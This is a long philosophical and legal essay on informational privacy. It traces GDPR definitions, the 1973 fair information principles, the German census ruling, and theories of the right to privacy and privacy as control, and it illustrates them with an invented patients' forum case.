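# Privacy ethics: control over personal information and the power of those who hold it

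## Personal information, the people it describes and those who hold it

Informational privacy is privacy with respect to facts about a person, such as their health, debts or whereabouts. Its ethics concerns what other people may find out and record about someone, and what they may do with the record. For a long time, the standard examples of those who gather such information were neighbours, newspapers and the police. Most current examples are companies and state bodies that keep files on very large numbers of people and use them to make decisions about those people or to sell them things.

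A *data subject* is the person whom a piece of information is about. A *data holder* is any company, state body or person that stores information about others and can use it. The usual starting point for defining personal information is the European Union's main privacy law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Under its *Article 4 Definitions*, personal information is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified by name, but also by location data, an online identifier or some mark of their physical, economic or social identity. The definition is very broad and includes information that is neither intimate nor embarrassing, such as a shoe size, if someone can tell whose it is.

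The legal term closest to "data holder" is "controller", which ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* explains as the party that decides why and how data is processed. "Data holder" is broader because it also covers a firm that stores records for a client. Such a firm may decide very little, but holding the records is enough to raise moral questions about it.

### What privacy is, and what it is not

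The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes three kinds of privacy distinguished by the philosopher Beate Roessler: local privacy (having a place, usually a home, to withdraw to), decisional privacy (freedom from interference in one's own choices) and informational privacy, which concerns who knows what about a person.

Constitutional protection of the home does not always cover information about it, as a German case shows. In 1983 the state planned a census with questions about people's dwellings, including the number of rooms, the heating and the rent, and some residents objected that this breached that protection. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, disagreed. The protection bars officials from entering a home or installing listening devices there, but it does not cover questions they can ask without going in. The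 state could therefore learn a good deal about somebody's home without infringing this right, so the objectors needed a right concerning information.

Decisional privacy is mostly an American topic. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 1965, when it overturned the convictions of two people who had given married couples advice about contraception. It extended the right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew that extension in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, European courts and theorists treat such matters as questions of personal freedom rather than privacy. It makes sense to separate the two here, because one can be violated without the other. A legislature can ban contraceptives without learning who uses them, and a pharmacist who gossips about customers does not stop them from buying what they like. In practice the two are connected,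 since officials who enforce a ban have to find out who broke it.

Privacy also differs from secrecy. Many people in a health system know what is in a patient's file, so it is hardly a secret, but it is still private.

Privacy as a condition differs from the right to privacy. Sissela Bok called privacy "the condition of being protected from unwanted access by others", and a person can have more or less of that condition. The right to privacy is a moral claim that other people act, or refrain from acting, in certain ways. A person can lose privacy without anyone violating her right to it. Suppose a commuter collapses on a train, and a stranger reads her medical bracelet and learns that she is diabetic. She has less privacy than before, but the stranger has done nothing wrong. So showing that a practice reduces people's privacy does not show that it wrongs them. An older version of the Stanford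 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for a case in between, where someone is insensitive to another's interest in privacy without violating any right.

Data protection is a body of law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) was the first international declaration to list it separately from privacy, with respect for private and family life in one article and the protection of personal data in the next. The two only partly overlap. Data protection law applies to a civil servant's office telephone number, which few people would call private. It does not cover information that no longer identifies anyone, according to the GDPR's preamble (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). It also has a purpose unconnected with privacy, which is to let personal data move freely within the EU. The regulation's first article forbids restricting that movement in the name of data protection (Hannes Snellman,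 *Chapter I*). Whether a company obeyed the law is therefore a separate question from whether it wronged anyone.

### From newspapers to data banks

The modern discussion starts with *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They complained that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded domestic life, and argued that the common law already contained a remedy.

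Courts already stopped people from publishing other people's letters and diaries, and usually explained this as protecting property. Warren and Brandeis thought the explanation failed. Suppose a husband's diary mentions that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. The law would stop a stranger from printing either the diary or the bare fact, even though the fact is not a literary work and has no price. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), an English court had even barred a catalogue that described etchings by Queen Victoria and her husband. Warren and Brandeis concluded that these rulings protected "inviolate personality" and were instances of a more general right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from Judge Cooley.

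Changes in photography explain why the call for a right to privacy arose when it did. When a portrait required a sitting, a photographer who misused it broke a contract or a confidence. Once cameras could photograph people without their knowledge, there was no contract to break, and the victim needed a right they could enforce against strangers.

Warren and Brandeis set limits on the right to privacy. A newspaper may mention the speech impediment of a would-be congressman, but not that of a private person who avoids publicity. The right ends when people publish the facts themselves, although telling others for a restricted purpose does not count as publishing. Truth is no defence, since the complaint is that the publisher depicted someone's private life at all. American courts came to accept the right over the following decades, and by 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser could sort their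 decisions into four wrongs, including intrusion into someone's seclusion and public disclosure of embarrassing facts. The original theory applies much better to newspapers than to unpublished files, because publication causes the central injury it describes.

Files became the main worry once governments and firms began to move their records onto computers. In 1967 Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of people to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. A few years later the US government appointed a committee of officials, executives, lawyers and computer scientists to study automated records. Probably most of its members began with no sense of urgency. After hearing more than 100 witnesses they had changed their minds, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) warned that record-keeping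 systems could affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems. It proposed five principles of fair information practice:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to learn what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to prevent the use of their information for a new purpose without their consent.
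- People must have a way to correct a record about themselves.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable for the intended use, and must guard against misuse.

The committee explained its thinking in a chapter that the campaign group EPIC has republished as *Safeguards for Privacy*. Dictionaries define privacy as seclusion and secrecy, which doesn't suit records, because they exist for at least one other person to use. Westin's definition was better because it made privacy compatible with disclosure, but it gave the data subject sole control. The committee pointed out that records usually serve both sides of a relationship. A hospital, for example, needs a patient's file as much as the patient does. The committee therefore proposed "mutuality", under which data subjects have a right to help decide what goes into a record and what happens to it.

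This was a sensible correction, but the committee conceded that its formula does not determine which data an organisation may record. An organisation could follow all five principles and still keep a file on everybody. According to CaveBear's *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, the principles nonetheless significantly influenced the US Privacy Act of 1974 and other federal and state laws.

West Germany had been passing data protection laws since 1970, but they had no constitutional foundation until the census case, as Garnett recounts in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*. The 1983 Census Act required residents, under threat of a fine, to state their religious membership, main source of income, occupation and means of transport to work. It also let the statistical offices compare answers with the civil registers and pass individual records, without names,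 to other authorities and to municipalities. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the questions on the condition that the legislature add safeguards, but struck down those transfers.

The Court noted that computers now allowed an authority to keep data indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with data from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile of a person. It conjectured that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will try not to stand out. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration, for example, may stay at home, and democracy suffers when citizens do that. From this the Court derived a right to "informational self-determination", the authority of individuals to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

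The words "in principle" in that sentence leave room for limits. The Court denied that anyone has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also describes the social world they share with others. An overriding public interest can justify a limit if a clear and proportionate statute sets it. The case also concerned only information that the state compels people to give, and the judges did not try to work out the right in full. Their remark about trivial facts applies more widely. They wrote that because a computer can link any item of data to any other, nobody can assume any longer that some data are insignificant, and the importance of an item depends on its possible uses.

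The EU issued a directive on data protection in 1995 and replaced it with the GDPR, which became enforceable in 2018 and brought large fines. Under the GDPR, consent is one of several grounds for using personal data. Another is the data holder's "legitimate interest", which must be weighed against the interests and rights of the person the data describes.

The regulation defines pseudonymised data as data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and secures. Whether such data are still personal was the issue in a dispute that followed the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The EU body in charge of failing banks had asked shareholders and creditors for comments and had passed these on in pseudonymised form. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in its *Judgment of the Court in Case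 C-413/23 P* (2025). Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the ruling as holding that opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, but that pseudonymised data which are personal for one holder are not always personal for a recipient. That depends on the circumstances, and in particular on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the data subject, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*.

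The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

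### A post on a patients' forum

In an invented case, a woman with multiple sclerosis joins a patients' forum under the name Heron. She writes that her hands go numb at work and that she has not told her employer, and she asks what others have done. Members read the post and some answer. The company that runs the site stores it, along with the email address she signed up with. Later the company sells a batch of posts to a data broker, a firm that buys and resells information about people. The broker combines Heron's post with other data and infers things she never wrote. Finally, an AI developer copies the post into a training set, the collection of text from which a language model learns.

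A single notion of privacy seems unlikely to cover what goes wrong here, if anything does, because the problem changes from one step to the next.

When members read the post, more people know about the illness, so on some definitions Heron has less privacy, but she wanted them to know. It is unclear how much of a claim she keeps over the information after sharing it. Warren and Brandeis held that telling people something for a restricted purpose is not publication, which suggests that a member who forwarded the post to Heron's employer would wrong her. But the idea of a restricted purpose is harder to apply to a forum that anyone can join in two minutes, a case they had no reason to provide for in 1890.

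The company stores the post, but perhaps no employee ever opens it. In that case, if privacy depends on what people actually know, her privacy has not changed. Yet the company can read the post whenever it likes and can connect Heron with an email address, and it may still be able to do both in ten years. That could already be a loss of privacy, or only the risk of one, or a different kind of problem, about the company's power over her.

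It is unclear whether Heron permitted the sale. When she joined, she ticked a box accepting terms that mentioned "partners". The 1973 principles require consent to a new purpose, and a tick made months earlier is weak evidence of it. Someone might also object that words from one patient to another don't belong in a broker's catalogue, whatever she ticked. If the company removes the email address before the sale, the post may be personal data for the company but not for the broker under the test in the Banco Popular case. It is hard to believe that the moral position changes in the same way, since the post still describes the same woman's hands.

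Next, the broker uses the post, the hours at which Heron writes and the purchases of other people with her illness to estimate that she will give up full-time work within two years. The German judges feared this kind of inference when they refused to call any data insignificant. It is also a problem for the idea that people control their information by choosing what to disclose, because Heron never disclosed this and may not know it herself. The estimate could also be false. The broker would then have learned no fact about her, but an insurer that connects the estimate with her and rejects her application would do the same damage.

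The AI developer has no interest in Heron herself and uses her post mainly as one of a great many samples of how people write, so it would be odd to accuse the developer of prying. But deleting the post from the forum no longer gets rid of it, and the finished model might repeat parts of it to a stranger. Nobody asked Heron or the other patients whether their conversations should go into a commercial product, and they could object to that even if the model never repeated any of them.

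## What a right to privacy protects, and whether it is a right of its own

Heron's case contains so many different complaints that one could doubt whether "privacy" names a single thing. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended that doubt in a 1975 article with the same title as Warren and Brandeis's. Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* opens with the remark that nobody seems to have a very clear idea what the right is. "To be let alone" is not an adequate definition. Police who use an X-ray device and an amplifier to watch and hear Smith through the walls of his house have let him alone, in the sense that they never went near him, yet most people would say they violated his privacy. Someone who hits Jones on the head with a brick has not let him alone, but that isn't a violation of privacy.

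### Thomson's reduction

Thomson's argument relies on a few cases. A couple shout at each other with the windows open, and a passer-by stops to listen. The passer-by may be rude but violates no right. Another couple quarrel quietly behind closed windows, and someone across the street violates a right by picking up their words with an amplifier. So does someone who uses an X-ray device to look at a pornographic picture that a man keeps locked in a wall-safe so that nobody else will see it.

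Thomson was happy to call it a right to privacy, but argued that other rights already explain the wrong:

- Ownership includes more than the right to sell a thing or keep it from thieves. It also includes the right that others not look at it without permission.
- People have rights over their bodies that resemble ownership. Nobody else may damage a woman's left knee, and nobody may touch it or look at it without her permission either. There is likewise a right not to be listened to. Thomson called such rights "un-grand", because nobody mentions them in lists of rights, and grouped them together as "the right over the person".
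- People can waive these rights, even through carelessness. The shouting couple did so when they left the windows open. Anyone who walks down a street waives the right not to be looked at.
- Every violation of the right to privacy violates one of these rights over property or the person, or some other familiar right.
- The familiar right is what explains the wrong. It is wrong to look into the safe because the man owns the picture, and "because he has a right to privacy" adds nothing.

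Thomson saw that even if every privacy right also belongs to some other group of rights, privacy could still be the more basic of the two. Her argument therefore also needs the claim that rights over property or the person always explain privacy rights. If they do, philosophers can stop looking for what privacy rights have in common. Thomson called this the "simplifying hypothesis", according to course notes from Pomona College.

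The argument works much better for how people obtain information than for what they do with it. Thomson held that merely knowing a fact about someone violates no right. If publishing the fact wrongs them, it must be because they have a right not to be caused distress, which she thought the public's right to a free press mostly overrides. She held that private gossip violates no right, however hurtful it is. Other notes from Pomona College object that property rights do not lapse when owners stop caring about their property, so it is unclear why a right over personal information should depend on distress. Distress is an especially poor basis for complaints about companies, since people often don't know that a company has a file on them.

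Thomson's most doubtful premise is probably the right not to be looked at. Lever (2011), in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property*, cites Stanley Benn's distinction between happening to see someone in the street and watching them closely, perhaps while making a record. If walking outside waived the right, both would be fine. Lever also points out that an open French window may permit a passer-by to overhear a quarrel, but it doesn't permit anyone to walk in and read Thomson's books. Lever explains why leaving the window open waives one right but not the other by how important each right is and which harms it guards against. This is awkward for Thomson, because we must know what a right is for before we can tell what a person has waived, and the obvious purpose of a right that concerns looking or listening is to protect privacy.

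Lever's best example is a pair of disputes between the novelist J. D. Salinger and Joyce Maynard, who had lived with him for ten months in 1972. Maynard published a memoir of that time. Salinger lost privacy, but he had no property claim against her, because nobody owns a shared history. Maynard also sold his letters. He could not stop the sale, but he persuaded a court that nobody should publish the contents without his permission, since he was their author. He relied on a property right in that dispute, but he wanted confidentiality rather than a share of the profits. So an interest in privacy explains why he asserted the property right, which reverses the order of Thomson's explanation.

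None of this proves that the right to privacy is distinct. To show that, a critic of Thomson has to name an interest that it protects but that rights over property and the person do not.

### Intrusion, friendship and autonomy

Thomas Scanlon replied in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that there is no single overarching right to privacy, but thought privacy rights have a common foundation in people's interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. He denied that he had any general right not to be looked at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought rights matching all his wishes about being looked at would be "too broad to be part of a workable system". He thought people instead have a set of conventional zones. Some are places, such as the home, and others are situations in which certain questions are out of order. Notes from Pomona College (2018)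 give Scanlon's example of someone who asks about salaries at a dinner party. Societies draw the zones differently, but Scanlon thought this mattered less than having some limits on observation that everybody understands.

This gives a different explanation of what is wrong with looking into the safe. If the man had only borrowed the picture, or if the safe were empty, the person with the X-ray device would seem to have wronged him just as much. That is easy to explain if the inside of a locked safe falls within his zone. Thomson could reply that the man still owns the safe. But he also owns his front door, and nobody needs permission to look at that. Thomson would have to say that he waives a right whenever he leaves the door in view, when it seems simpler to say that he never had that right.

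The weak point of Scanlon's account is its reliance on convention. Conventions can protect the wrong things, as feminist critics of privacy have argued about violence in the home, and they can also disappear. According to notes from Pomona College (2019), devices now observe people everywhere, so the worry has to shift to what happens to the observations. Scanlon's zones offer little help there. In the example in Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy*, someone voluntarily sends a picture from a phone and then worries that others will publish it, although nobody has intruded. And if companies make tracking normal, the zones shrink. Scanlon could still say that a society with too few limits fails to serve the interest behind them, but his objection would then rest on that interest rather than on convention.

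Charles Fried and James Rachels thought that the interest lay in personal relationships. Fried argued in 1968 that love, friendship and trust depend on sharing things with some people and withholding them from others. Rachels began *Why privacy is important* (1975) with Scanlon's question about the special interest, and granted that it has no single simple answer. People sometimes want to hide facts that would embarrass or harm them, but Rachels also wanted to explain why someone with nothing to hide would care about privacy. He argued that people behave differently as friends, parents, patients and employees, and that these differences partly make the relationships what they are. If a manager joins two old friends at every lunch, the friends will soon talk like colleagues. So people need control over who has access to them and to information about them. Rachels included this control in his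 definition of privacy, which Malloggi (2017) quotes.

Jeffrey Reiman objected in 1976 that this view misunderstands intimacy. A patient can tell an analyst far more than he tells his wife without being closer to the analyst, because closeness depends on caring about each other. The view also has trouble with people who have or want few relationships, since a hermit has as strong a complaint as anyone else if a stranger reads his diary.

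Accounts based on autonomy do cover the hermit. Benn argued that being watched can change a person's view of what he is doing, because he has to see it through someone else's eyes. A watcher who ignores his wishes therefore fails to respect him as someone who makes choices. The victim of a hidden watcher notices nothing, but Benn argued that secret observation still deceives him about his own situation, so that he acts for reasons that don't hold. Beate Roessler similarly argues that people need reasonably secure expectations about what others know about them to live autonomously, since they decide how to behave on that basis. Roessler (2007) asks both what is wrong with companies handing out personal data and why people mind when close friends repeat what they were told.

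Autonomy is a very broad interest, though, and a bad school can restrict it without violating anybody's privacy. Liao describes something narrower, a "personal agential realm" in which people work out their identity, values and plans. Examples include a diary, medical records and conversations with a best friend. Liao's account is better, but shopping records seem to fall outside the realm until someone draws a conclusion from them. Roessler's version also has trouble with a state that announces it is reading everyone's messages. People would have accurate expectations about what the state knew, but no privacy. To rule out this case, Roessler has to say which expectations an autonomous person is entitled to, and accuracy alone doesn't settle that.

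### Self-presentation and oblivion

Marmor (2015), in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, concedes that lawyers and philosophers apply the word "privacy" to a very mixed set of cases, but argues that the right is grounded in a single interest, which is having reasonable control over how we present ourselves to others. People can have this control only if their surroundings are fairly predictable, so that voices don't carry through closed windows and nobody can see into a safe. On this view, a person violates the right by manipulating those surroundings without adequate justification, in a way that significantly reduces someone's ability to choose what to reveal. Someone who uses the amplifier or the X-ray device does this, but the passer-by who listens to the shouting couple hasn't manipulated anything. Marmor can thus agree with Thomson about all the cases without positing a general right not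 to be looked at.

Marmor's account depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Nobody can stop neighbours from forming opinions, and Richard Posner complained that people use control over information to mislead others. Marmor therefore needs to say how much control is enough, which is a separate problem from defining control over information. The interest also presupposes an audience, which fits a quarrel or a dinner party better than a database.

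Lowry Pressly, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *The Right to Oblivion* (2024) that privacy is valuable because it prevents information about people from being created at all. He accepts that people should have rights to control information about themselves, but denies that such control is the purpose of privacy. "Oblivion" is his word for a state in which there is no information one way or the other. It differs from secrecy, in which someone knows a fact and hides it. Pressly thinks people need oblivion to trust one another and to believe that they can still change.

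One of Pressly's cases is a motel owner who built peepholes, spied on his guests and kept meticulous records. The guests never found out, as Currier (2025) recounts in *Can We Still Recover the Right to Be Left Alone?* Nobody was embarrassed and no friendship changed, but the owner surely wronged the guests. The case is a serious problem for Fried and Rachels. It gives weaker support to Pressly's own theory, because Thomson can say that people in a closed room have not waived the right not to be looked at, and Benn can say that the owner deceived his guests about their situation.

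Pressly's theory is also less useful for information that has to exist. A hospital can't treat multiple sclerosis without recording it, and patients care a great deal about who sees the record. In another of Pressly's cases, a German man convicted of murdering two people on a yacht in the early 1980s sued *Der Spiegel* four decades later to have articles about the conviction removed from the public internet. A court agreed that easy access to them affected his interest in self-determination. It is reasonable to want to let people change, but information about the conviction had always existed, so here Pressly seems to be defending something more like forgetting. In *The Right to Oblivion*, a review of the book, Skinner-Thompson (2025) adds that Pressly treats privacy as equally important to everyone, although immigrants and queer people, for example, face much worse consequences when they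 lose it.

### A family of related problems

Given so many candidates, the legal scholar Daniel Solove has recommended since the early 2000s that we stop looking for a single answer, and he defends this view again in *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove 2026). He borrows an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games have no one feature in common but share overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. Solove thinks the same is true of privacy. He argues that a definition wide enough to fit every use of the word would include nearly everything, and any narrower one would leave out things that matter. So he treats "privacy" as an umbrella term for a group of related problems, and recommends studying those problems.

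Solove and Thomson both deny that privacy has a common core, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Thomson inferred that other rights explain everything a right to privacy would protect. Raymond Geuss, who sided with her, thought the goods people call "privacy" are often very valuable but have little to do with one another. Solove thinks these goods are related closely enough to discuss together, and he fears that courts and legislators with a narrow definition will ignore harms that don't fit it.

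Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, argue that Solove's approach gives up too much. They claim that, in practice, a harm counts as a privacy problem under this approach if courts, officials and established scholars talk about it as one. They list cases that would all fit at a privacy law conference, including a police drone that looks through an upstairs window, farm robots that collect data with cameras, and a renter who loses an apartment because an automated check confused her with women who had criminal records. They argue that a fake news screenshot on TikTok would not fit there, and that nobody can explain why.

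Angel and Calo's more important complaint is that treating discrimination as a privacy harm makes conflicts between privacy and equality harder to describe. To find out whether a lender's software discriminates by race, an auditor may need data on applicants' race, which the applicants might prefer to keep to themselves. If discrimination is also a privacy harm, this becomes a conflict between two privacy interests, which is no easier to resolve. Angel and Calo also worry that a sceptical court will take discrimination less seriously once someone has labelled it a privacy harm. Solove replies that definitions that are too narrow do the real damage, because they lead officials to overlook harms altogether.

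He may well be right about officials. But resemblance to other privacy problems is not a reason to think a practice wrongs people. Someone who accepts the family view can no longer argue that a practice is wrong simply because it violates privacy, and has to say in each case what interest is at stake. This loss seems tolerable, since several of the interests above explain some cases well and it was never obvious that one of them had to explain them all. The alternative is a very loose definition. *Unity in Privacy Diversity* proposes that privacy means having spaces in which people can be themselves, which fits a diary or a patients' forum but doesn't describe well what is wrong with a secret credit file.

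### Institutions that the data subject never meets

Most of the cases so far involve someone who looks, listens or tells, but the data broker that buys Heron's post does none of these in the ordinary sense. Thomson's rights over property and the person hardly apply to the broker, because it bought the post from the company that stored it and made its estimate without observing her. Appeals to friendship do not help much either, because what the broker learns about her illness does not change her friendships unless the information gets back to someone she knows. Embarrassment requires an audience, and possibly no one at the broker will ever read what she wrote.

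*Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) draws a more useful distinction, between the unpleasant sense of being observed and the unexpected or forced use of a person's information against them. The second kind of harm can occur without anyone looking at the data. Heron suffers this harm if an insurer's software rejects her because of the broker's estimate, even if she never learns why.

Her interest in self-presentation is also at stake, though indirectly. She does not present herself to the broker, but she does to the insurer when she fills in its form, and by then the insurer has a description of her that she cannot see or answer. Roessler's interest in secure expectations fits her case even better. Heron decides when to tell her employer, and perhaps whether to take on a mortgage, on the assumption that only other patients have read about her hands.

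Pressly's theory fits medical records awkwardly, but it suits the broker's estimate that Heron will give up full-time work within two years. That information did not exist until the broker produced it, and Heron may not have decided yet. If lenders and employers act on the estimate, they could even help make it true. Her hospital holds the same diagnosis, probably in more detail, but seems to threaten none of these interests as long as it uses the file only to treat her.

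## What it means to control information about oneself

Heron chose to tell the hospital about her illness, but nobody asked her about the data broker's estimate. That is an obvious explanation of why the broker threatens her and the hospital doesn't. Many lawyers and philosophers have generalised this explanation into the *control account*, on which privacy, or the right to it, consists in control over information about oneself or over access to it. The idea is popular in industry too. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, as saying that people don't want complete privacy but "control over what they share and what they don't".

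Alan Westin's 1967 definition is the standard statement of the view that privacy is control over information about oneself. It defines privacy as a claim to determine what others learn about one. This confuses having privacy with having a right to it, and leaves unclear what a person must be able to do to "determine" what others learn.

Julie Inness defined control more precisely in 1992, saying that we control a situation when there is "a reasonable probability that we could regulate the outcome" without resorting to emergency manoeuvres. Someone who has to hide under the bed from a Peeping Tom has therefore lost control, even if he never sees her. Leonhard Menges, in *Three Control Views on Privacy*, compares this to kidnappers who lock a man in a room with a window he could climb out of. He can still get away, but they have reduced his control over where he goes by leaving him only bad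 options.

Adam Moore defines the right to privacy as a right to control "access to and uses of" places, bodies and personal information. He thinks that someone who uses an X-ray device to look into another person's safe violates this right even if he immediately forgets what he saw. But if a gust of wind knocks down a couple's front door and a neighbour washing his car overhears their quiet quarrel, nobody has violated their right to privacy.

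### Positive, negative and republican control

In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) distinguish three possible meanings of "control". Let P be a piece of personal information about A, and B be someone else.

- A has *positive control* over access to P if and only if A tries, or could try, to give B actual access to P, and succeeds.
- A has *negative control* over access to P if and only if A is capable of preventing B, who attempts to gain access, from accessing P.
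- A has *republican control* if and only if B does not have the ability to get access to P.

The names come from political philosophy. Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty, and in Philip Pettit's republican theory, people are unfree while someone else has the power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

A case of two co-workers shows that losing positive control can't be what violates the right to privacy. Smith likes to tell colleagues about his sex life. One day Jones sees another story coming and puts his fingers in his ears, but Smith finishes it anyway. Smith lacked positive control because he tried to give Jones access to personal information and failed, but it would be absurd to say that Jones violated his privacy. Now suppose that Peter was also in the room, unnoticed, and later repeats the story to Jones. Peter does violate Smith's right,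 because Smith had no chance to keep him from hearing it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that a control account of the right should concern only negative control.

Menges agrees about the co-workers but doesn't think the case is decisive. A defender of the older view could say that the relevant choice is whether to release information, and Smith did release his story, although Jones didn't hear it. Menges therefore imagines someone who emails friends in a distant country that she has fallen in love, but whose housemate has hacked the email service so that every message arrives encrypted and unreadable. The housemate restricts her freedom by taking away her option of telling them, but it would be odd to call this a loss of privacy. The same is true on a larger scale of the internet blackout in Belarus during the protests of August 2020. Charles Fried's version of the control account, on which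 a person with privacy can grant or deny access, is therefore half wrong, because only the ability to deny access seems to matter for privacy.

Negative control also needs some qualifications. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt imagine a country whose law forces everyone, at the age of 20, to give very personal information to one of fifty companies. Sarah can refuse any particular company, and she chooses one at random from the two she doesn't dislike. They argue that her right is still violated because she can't refuse them all. A settings page has the same fault if every option involves some data collection, however many options there are. They also agree with Moore about the gust of wind. On their final definition, B violates A's right to privacy exactly when B does, and is responsible for doing, something that takes away A's negative control over P against A's will.

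Critics soon found counterexamples to this definition. Lauritz Munch and Björn Lundgren independently described a man who owns a device that can block his neighbour's wiretap. In Munch's version, the man chooses not to use it. He can prevent access, so he has negative control, yet the neighbour violates his right to privacy by listening in. Menges objected instead to Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's claim that nobody loses negative control until someone attempts to get the information, because a capability can disappear without any attempt. If someone slips a truth drug into a guest's drink at a party, she can no longer keep secrets, even if nobody asks her anything.

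Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) accept the wiretapping counterexample in their reply, *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*. They point out that a burglar violates an owner's rights even if the owner could have fought him off. As a starting point, they propose that A keeps negative control over information as long as B does not try to access it, or tries and fails because of A's countermeasures, chance or B's incompetence.

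The repair works, but on the new version A loses control only if B actually gets the information. Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, concludes that an account of the condition of privacy based on negative control now has the same implications as its main rival, the *access account*, on which privacy is lost only when someone actually accesses the information. The notion of control then adds hardly anything. An account based on republican control would still differ from the access account, because A loses republican control as soon as B is able to access the information. But Jeffrey Reiman pointed out that burglars are able to break into most houses, and it would be strange to infer that nobody has any privacy at home.

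### Lundgren's dilemma

The control account also has difficulty with voluntary disclosure. William Parent objected in 1983 that someone who freely tells a friend every intimate fact about herself is exercising control over the information, but also seems to be giving up privacy. If she is, she loses her privacy by exercising the control that was supposed to constitute it. If she has as much privacy as before, even though her friend now knows everything, the account seems to misdescribe her situation.

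Defenders of the control account could reply that she has less control afterwards, because the friend can repeat what she said. In *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control* (2020), Lundgren argues that this reply gives the wrong result in Kevin Macnish's example of a man who leaves his diary in a café and finds half an hour later that a stranger has kept it safe without opening it. If people have less privacy whenever they have less control, the man lost some privacy, which Macnish and Lundgren both deny. Defenders could instead say that people have privacy to the degree that others respect that they *should* have control. The stranger did respect this, so the man lost no privacy. But the friend who listens to a confession may respect it just as much, so the confession wouldn't reduce privacy either, and Parent's objection would apply again. Lundgren concludes that privacy is not a kind of control,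 and that the right to privacy can't be defined in terms of control either, since privacy is the object of that right.

That last step is probably the weakest part of the argument. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answer it with the example of a stolen car. The thief possesses the car, but the owner keeps the right to control it, so we can define ownership partly in terms of control without defining possession that way. Similarly, having privacy could depend on what others know, while the right to privacy gives people authority over whether others come to know it. On this view, the woman in Parent's case has less privacy than before, but nobody has wronged her, because she used her own authority. Someone who defines the right to privacy as control can therefore concede that disclosure reduces privacy, though this doesn't settle what control the right protects.

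### Source control

In *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, Menges (2020) defends the more ambitious claim that the condition of privacy is itself a kind of control. He argues that Lundgren's objections depend on equating control with effective choice, the ability to settle whether something happens. He finds a different notion of control in theories of moral responsibility.

The model goes back to an example of John Locke's. A man decides to stay in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, not knowing that the only door is locked. He has no effective choice about staying, but he stays because he wants to. Harry Frankfurt's cases have the same structure. In one, Jones plans to shoot Smith. Black, who also wants Smith dead, has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he did it for his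 own reasons, and most people think he is responsible. Menges says that Jones has *source control* over the shooting because it comes from him in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like that of a brainwashed killer, who is also the source of a killing in some sense.

Menges then applies the idea to information. A person has privacy with respect to a piece of information if and only if, should it flow to others at all, she is the right kind of source of that flow. He admits that he doesn't know exactly what the right kind is. To illustrate the account he borrows one of Frankfurt's ideas, on which the flow has to come from the person's desire that the information flow in this way and from her further desire to have that desire. The cases then come out as follows:

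- Nobody reads the diary in the café, so nothing flows and its owner keeps his privacy.
- A couple leave a live-streaming camera on by accident. Information flows, but not because they want it to, so they lose privacy.
- A couple plan to broadcast themselves but forget to turn the camera on, and a software bug does it for them. They get what they wanted, but their wanting it didn't produce the flow. Menges thinks they lose privacy, and reports that people's intuitions differ.
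- The philosopher Peter Railton spoke openly about his depression in a 2015 lecture and allowed others to put the text online. Assuming that he had full control over what he did, he was the right kind of source and lost no privacy.

This answers both parts of Lundgren's dilemma with a single definition. Although people lose source control only when information gets out, the definition differs from the access account in Railton's case. His audience gained access to personal information, which is enough to reduce his privacy on the access account. For Menges, access reduces privacy only when the person is not the source. Someone could object that being a source isn't really control. Menges replies that philosophers of responsibility routinely call it control, and that his account would be just as interesting under another name.

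The verdict on Railton is hard to accept, though. Menges compares him to someone who confides in a friend, and argues that both let people into their private realm without giving it up. In his later paper he adds that people who reveal something now can threaten their *future* privacy, because listeners may pass it on. This describes confiding in a friend well, but is less convincing for a text that anyone can download, since listeners have hardly anything left to leak. It would be strange to call Railton's depression as private as it ever was. Still, nobody who heard the lecture seems to have wronged him, so source control looks more plausible as an account of the right to privacy than of the condition of privacy.

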